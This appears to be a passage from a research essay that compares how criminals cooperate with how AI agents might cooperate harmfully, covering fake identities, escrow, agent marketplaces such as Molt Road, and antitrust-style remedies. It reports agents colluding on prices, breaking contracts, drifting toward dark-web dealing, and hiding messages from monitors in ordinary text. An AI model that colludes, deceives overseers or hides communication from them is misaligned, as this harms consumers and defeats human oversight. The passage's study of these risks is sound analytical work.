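Fraudsters adopted smart contracts early, mainly to cheat the people who used them. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2017) found that about 10 percent of 1,384 contracts with published code were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. These schemes accounted for only about 0.05 percent of transactions. *Forsage* (2021) examines a later smart-contract pyramid scheme, which Montana's securities regulator ordered to stop in 2021.

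Wallet drainers come closer to what Juels and colleagues envisioned. Developers rent these programs, which empty cryptocurrency wallets, to affiliates who find the victims. Some drainers use a smart contract to divide each theft automatically between developer and affiliate. Such a contract would have protected the affiliate who accused ALPHV of keeping the whole Change Healthcare ransom.

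## How far the comparison with criminals carries over to AI agents

A smart contract that divides stolen money works the same way whoever signs it, but many of the other devices criminals use depend on criminals having relatives, fearing prison and being unable to easily replace their personal histories. The argument's fourth premise, that devices built for AI agents share the relevant properties, therefore has to be checked feature by feature.

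| Feature | Criminals | AI agents | Effect on harmful cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new identity | Weeks of lower earnings for a darknet seller, and far more for a mafioso | Often a few cents | Harder to support with ratings, but also harder to punish |
| Memory | Nobody can erase it | Owners can copy, read or delete it | Depends on who controls the memory |
| Ability to inspect a partner | Gossip and guesswork | Good between copies of one model, or where code is open | Easier |
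| Exposure to punishment | Prison, violence, threats to family | Lost deposits, and lawsuits against the owner | Harder, unless there are deposits |
| Speed | Days or weeks per deal | Seconds | Easier if news of cheating travels as fast |
| Who owns the infrastructure | Often the criminals | Mostly lawful companies | Harder, except on open systems |

### Cheap names and growing temptation

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, had more than 1.5 million registered agents. Security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government. Fortune (2026) quoted a description of the network as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

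Names that are easy to replace are a problem for any rating system, but Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that success makes the problem worse. In their model, a better reputation brings an agent more business and therefore more money to steal. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 a week and honestly earns 10 percent of it. If it disappears with one week's money, it gains an extra $900. Rebuilding its business under a new name means five weeks without income, a loss of $500, so it ends up $400 ahead. A $500 fee for each new name would deter this agent, but not one that handles $2,000 a week, which would gain $1,800 and lose $1,500, including the fee. A deposit equal to half of each agent's weekly business would deter both. Gatta and colleagues warn that such deposits also make honest work more expensive.

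Other researchers are trying to make fake identities less useful. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, rate sellers by following chains of past payments from a buyer's own trusted partners. They used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost the equivalent of a fifth of the buyers' total spending, which made them about 23 times harder to manipulate than ratings from a standard method based on similarity. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a related idea to payments, so that attackers cannot increase the amount honest agents will risk on them by creating more identities.

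Payment histories do not show whether a purchase harmed anyone. Thieves who regularly buy from each other also leave a chain of real payments, which they could use to vet newcomers. Better protection against fake names would therefore make honest trade easier, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to harmful cooperation among agents.

Names that are easy to replace make it harder for authorities to enforce bans. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that a developer could change a banned model by 1 percent and release it under a new name. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different one.

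### Memory, copies and speed

A mafioso who becomes a state witness can describe decades of crimes, but an AI agent may be unable to describe a deal because its owner can delete its record of it. Wiping agents' memories ended most of the collusion in Cahyono's experiments, so a marketplace operator could break up a colluding pair that way. An owner could also wipe an agent's memory to destroy evidence.

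Agents may also know their partners unusually well, because many run on the same few models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an agent might reason that a copy of itself will probably make the same choice it does, so if it cooperates, the copy will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but an agent that accepts it could cooperate with its copy even if they meet only once, without a deposit or a reputation. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when their algorithms differed.

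Agents can also trade "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight", as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write in *Virtual Agent Economies*. Faster trading might seem to discourage cheating, because a cheat gives up more future deals. But a fast trader can also cheat more partners before anyone hears about it. In the game of the thief and the buyer, suppose that news of cheating takes L rounds to reach new partners. A cheat earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, while an honest trader always earns 3. Honesty pays when

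3 ≥ 5(1 − δᴸ) + δᴸ, that is, when δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

Here δᴸ is today's value of one unit of gain received when the news arrives. Suppose an agent discounts the future only because the authorities may shut it down, and there is an even chance that they will do so within a month. The agent has reason to stay honest if the news spreads within a month, whether it trades once a day or once a second. Faster news strengthens that reason. A public register can spread news in seconds, while a human investigator may need weeks to notice that anything is wrong, and this difference favors agents whose deals harm outsiders.

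### Punishment and ownership

Nobody can imprison an AI agent or threaten its family. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them. It concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives, since their owners might otherwise encourage them to cheat for profit. Hostages and shared secrets can still bind the owners, but they don't obviously bind the agents, so agreements between agents have to rely more on deposits.

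The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that agents mostly depend on lawful companies. The company that supplies a model can train it to refuse a harmful deal, a marketplace can read its users' messages, and the issuer of a digital dollar can freeze a wallet. A darknet market's operator would not want to do any of this. But someone can also remove a freely available model's tendency to refuse, run it on their own computer, and use a blockchain that no single company can shut down. Reid and colleagues call such settings open environments and note that nobody there has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to enforce a shutdown everywhere.

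Lawful ownership also helps only if the owner wants to prevent the harm. Reid and colleagues observe that when pricing agents collude, the company that deployed them typically benefits at consumers' expense.

The fourth premise therefore holds best for contracts, deposits and escrow, which need only money and a rule about who gets it. It is weaker for ratings as long as a new name is almost free, and weakest for hostages.

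### Four predictions that could fail

If the comparison with criminals is useful, it should predict what happens as more agents trade with strangers. One prediction is that tools open to any agreement will attract harmful ones. Someone tried to create a market for such agreements almost immediately. The security site Infostealers (2026) reports that a marketplace called Molt Road appeared on February 1, 2026. Vectra AI's *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* reports that its creator described an early version as "Silk Road but for agents". Listings included forged credentials, memory wipes and identity laundering. However, the site also set agents daily quests that encouraged them to post listings, so the listings are poor evidence of real sales.

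Agents might also seek out such markets without anyone telling them to. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose. The ways to recover them were often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web.

A good way to test the prediction would be to add escrow to some agent marketplaces but not to similar ones, since a single bad deal among millions would be too little evidence to confirm it. If the number of completed harmful deals did not rise where escrow was available, the prediction would be wrong.

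Trust should also become something that people sell. MolTrust already offers agents a signed trust score that is valid for seven days, and it lists several competing services. These offers show that sellers exist, but not that they have many buyers. The prediction would be wrong if agents traded heavily with strangers for several years and relied on free public records, so that no firm could support itself by selling scores, guarantees or escrow. If such firms succeed, any that are paid by the agents they rate will have a reason to favor those customers, as the camorrista did in the Neapolitan horse market.

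The history of darknet markets suggests that closing one venue for harmful deals will move them to another. Agents may move even faster than drug sellers, because a blockchain identity can outlast any marketplace that uses it. This prediction would be wrong if harmful deals across all venues were still at less than half their earlier level three months after a major closure. That could happen if a few companies control the models and payment systems and all refuse the same customers, a situation criminal markets have seldom faced.

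The least certain prediction is that private enforcers will appear where lawful enforcement is missing, as mafiosi did in Sicily. A mild version is already taking shape in ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, a customer deposits payment for a job and an evaluator decides whether the provider receives it. False reviews cost little in Xiong and colleagues' data, so an enforcer could also threaten to ruin an agent's rating unless its owner paid a debt, or use the same threat to extort money from an owner who owed nothing.

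But when the average payment is nine cents, it may be easier to accept some losses, as sellers of black-market cigarettes can. Evidence against the prediction would be a large trade beyond the reach of the courts that lasts for years without anyone selling arbitration, guarantees or retaliation.

### Whether better cooperation helps on balance

Even if all four predictions come true, the tools could do more good than harm. Dafoe and colleagues propose that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to improve welfare overall. They call this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, and offer three arguments for it.

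They observe that cooperation by definition benefits the people who cooperate, while any harm to people left out is a second-order effect. If everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct benefits should often outweigh the harm. But indirect harm can be large. A cartel's customers lose more than its members gain, and their own ability to cooperate helps them only if they know about the cartel and can organize against it. The owner of a stolen bank account usually learns of the sale too late. The argument is more convincing where potential victims also get better tools, for example if banks' agents can warn each other about stolen accounts within seconds.

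Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in cooperative ability add up, while gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chance of winning. The truce between El Salvador's gangs is a difficult case for this argument, because businesses paid the gangs more after the gangs stopped fighting each other. Coercive abilities cancel out only between opponents of similar strength who remain opponents.

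Their last argument is that large cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic or quarrelsome ones, since cells combined into organisms, and tribes into cities and then states. However, a group can outlast its rivals without treating its members well, let alone the people it conquers. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, and if so, the groups that lost suffered a great deal of harm.

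None of these objections refutes the hypothesis, which is about the overall balance. Lawful trade is much larger than crime, and better contracts and ratings help both. The evidence from crime is mainly relevant to the condition that gains be widely shared. If companies get capable agents years before their customers do, the hypothesis gives little basis for predicting what will happen in the meantime.

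### Promises and threats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* focuses more on what a commitment is used for. It calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because the same ability makes threats credible. One of its examples is ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files. If a program automatically released a tested decryption key when the victim paid, a gang could demand almost the full cost of rebuilding the files.

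A commitment can also be dangerous because nobody can withdraw it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses Perimeter to show how a deterrent can leave little chance to correct a mistake. The paper recommends keeping people in control of high-stakes decisions and designing commitments that agents can renegotiate. But a threat is sometimes credible only because nobody can intervene, so anyone who wants to make threats has a reason to avoid these safeguards.

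The survey is more hopeful about reputation. An agent that wants a reputation for carrying out threats must absorb the losses from doing so and escape later punishment, which the survey considers impractical in many cases. Mafiosi managed both for generations, though frightened witnesses and weak courts helped them. An agent that changes its name to avoid punishment would lose its frightening reputation each time.

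These concerns are compatible with the hypothesis of Dafoe and colleagues, who also note that commitment helps people make threats. The practical question is whether researchers can develop the safer tools first. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in a course for researchers, compares this to having seat belts before fast cars. It also concedes that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, which makes it hard to know which tools are safer.

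### Consent from everyone except the victim

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments several parties make together, such as contracts, may favor cooperation more than commitments one party makes alone. A system that accepted only joint commitments would block many threats, because a blackmailer could no longer bind himself to a threat without his victim's agreement.

Requiring every party to consent to a contract would not block a cartel, because all its members agree. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* describes a contract as an agreement that all agents can observe and sign off on, but "all" means the agents making the deal. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach to contracts and mediators "morality-agnostic". Joint consent protects the parties from each other but does not protect a cardholder whose stolen number they are trading. Requiring the consent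 of everyone affected would protect the cardholder, but someone would have to identify all those people, and any of them could veto a useful deal.

### Borrowing from antitrust

Antitrust law, by contrast, exists to protect people outside the agreement. Idowu and colleagues examine how its methods might work on AI agents.

Sanctions could include lower rewards, fewer tools or exclusion from a marketplace. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, pricing programs learned to collude until the researchers penalized prices above the market average. Collusion then fell sharply, and it almost disappeared when the penalty was large. Such a penalty protects customers, but the researchers controlled how the programs learned. A marketplace that hosts other companies' agents can only exclude them, and they may come back under new names.

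Leniency would reward the first agent to defect from a colluding group. Under a rule proposed by Banerjee, the authority promises to support the income of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the promise is believable, sellers race to cut prices and the authority never has to pay. Customers benefit without complaining or even knowing about the collusion. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might report innocent rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards.

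Leniency is also designed for colluders that know they are colluding and want to hide it. An agent that learned to charge high prices through trial and error may not know it has anything to confess. Some agents also confess without a reward. In a small exploratory test by Cahyono, colluding agents accepted their partners' work without the required log, then told an auditor that the log had never arrived, and none covered for its partner. The test used a single model, and agents trained to avoid penalties might be less frank.

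AI agents should be easier to monitor than human cartels, since a marketplace can record every message, bid and payment. But agents can hide messages in ordinary text. In tests that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes, GPT-4 passed hidden messages undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that better models may be better at hiding them. Monitoring protects outsiders only if it checks for harm to them. A marketplace that checks only whether sellers deliver will miss sellers who reliably deliver stolen data.

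Changes in market design could make collusion harder to sustain. Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, delayed information about competitors, a mixture of different models, and names that change over time so that agents cannot form lasting partnerships. Changing names would conflict with reputation systems and with penalties that follow an agent from deal to deal, because both need lasting names. A marketplace could reduce the conflict by hiding names from other traders while keeping a permanent record for itself, but its users would then have to trust it.

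All these methods require someone to decide which cooperation is harmful. In a price-fixing case, a court can compare prices with those in a competitive market. For many things agents may do together, nobody yet knows what normal competition looks like. Strict rules could also stop useful cooperation.

### Reputation pools and named owners

Reid and colleagues recommend smart contracts and reputation systems as protection against agents that bargain dishonestly. They also describe how one agent could manipulate a shared reputation pool by posing as many agents and vouching for itself, and how a colluding group could do so by shaping the records that newcomers rely on. They think a sound system would have to resist fake identities and counter language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. They found no system in use that did either as of August 2026. Ramji and colleagues'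 payment-based ratings address fake identities, but their results come from simulated attacks.

Meeting both requirements would protect customers, because the records would show more accurately whether an agent keeps its promises. It would not help outsiders, who have had no dealings with the agent that they could review. A reputation system could let outsiders file complaints, but competitors would then have another way to make false accusations, and someone would have to investigate the complaints.

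A different proposal from Reid and colleagues, linking each agent to a verified owner, may do more for outsiders. They aim partly to expose groups of fake reviewers, but the link would also give a defrauded cardholder someone to sue or report to the police. Nobody would have to decide in advance which deals are harmful, though a widely trusted body would have to issue the identities, and none exists yet. A criminal who runs his own agent would have no reason to register it honestly, so the protection would depend on lawful marketplaces and payment companies refusing agents without a verified owner.
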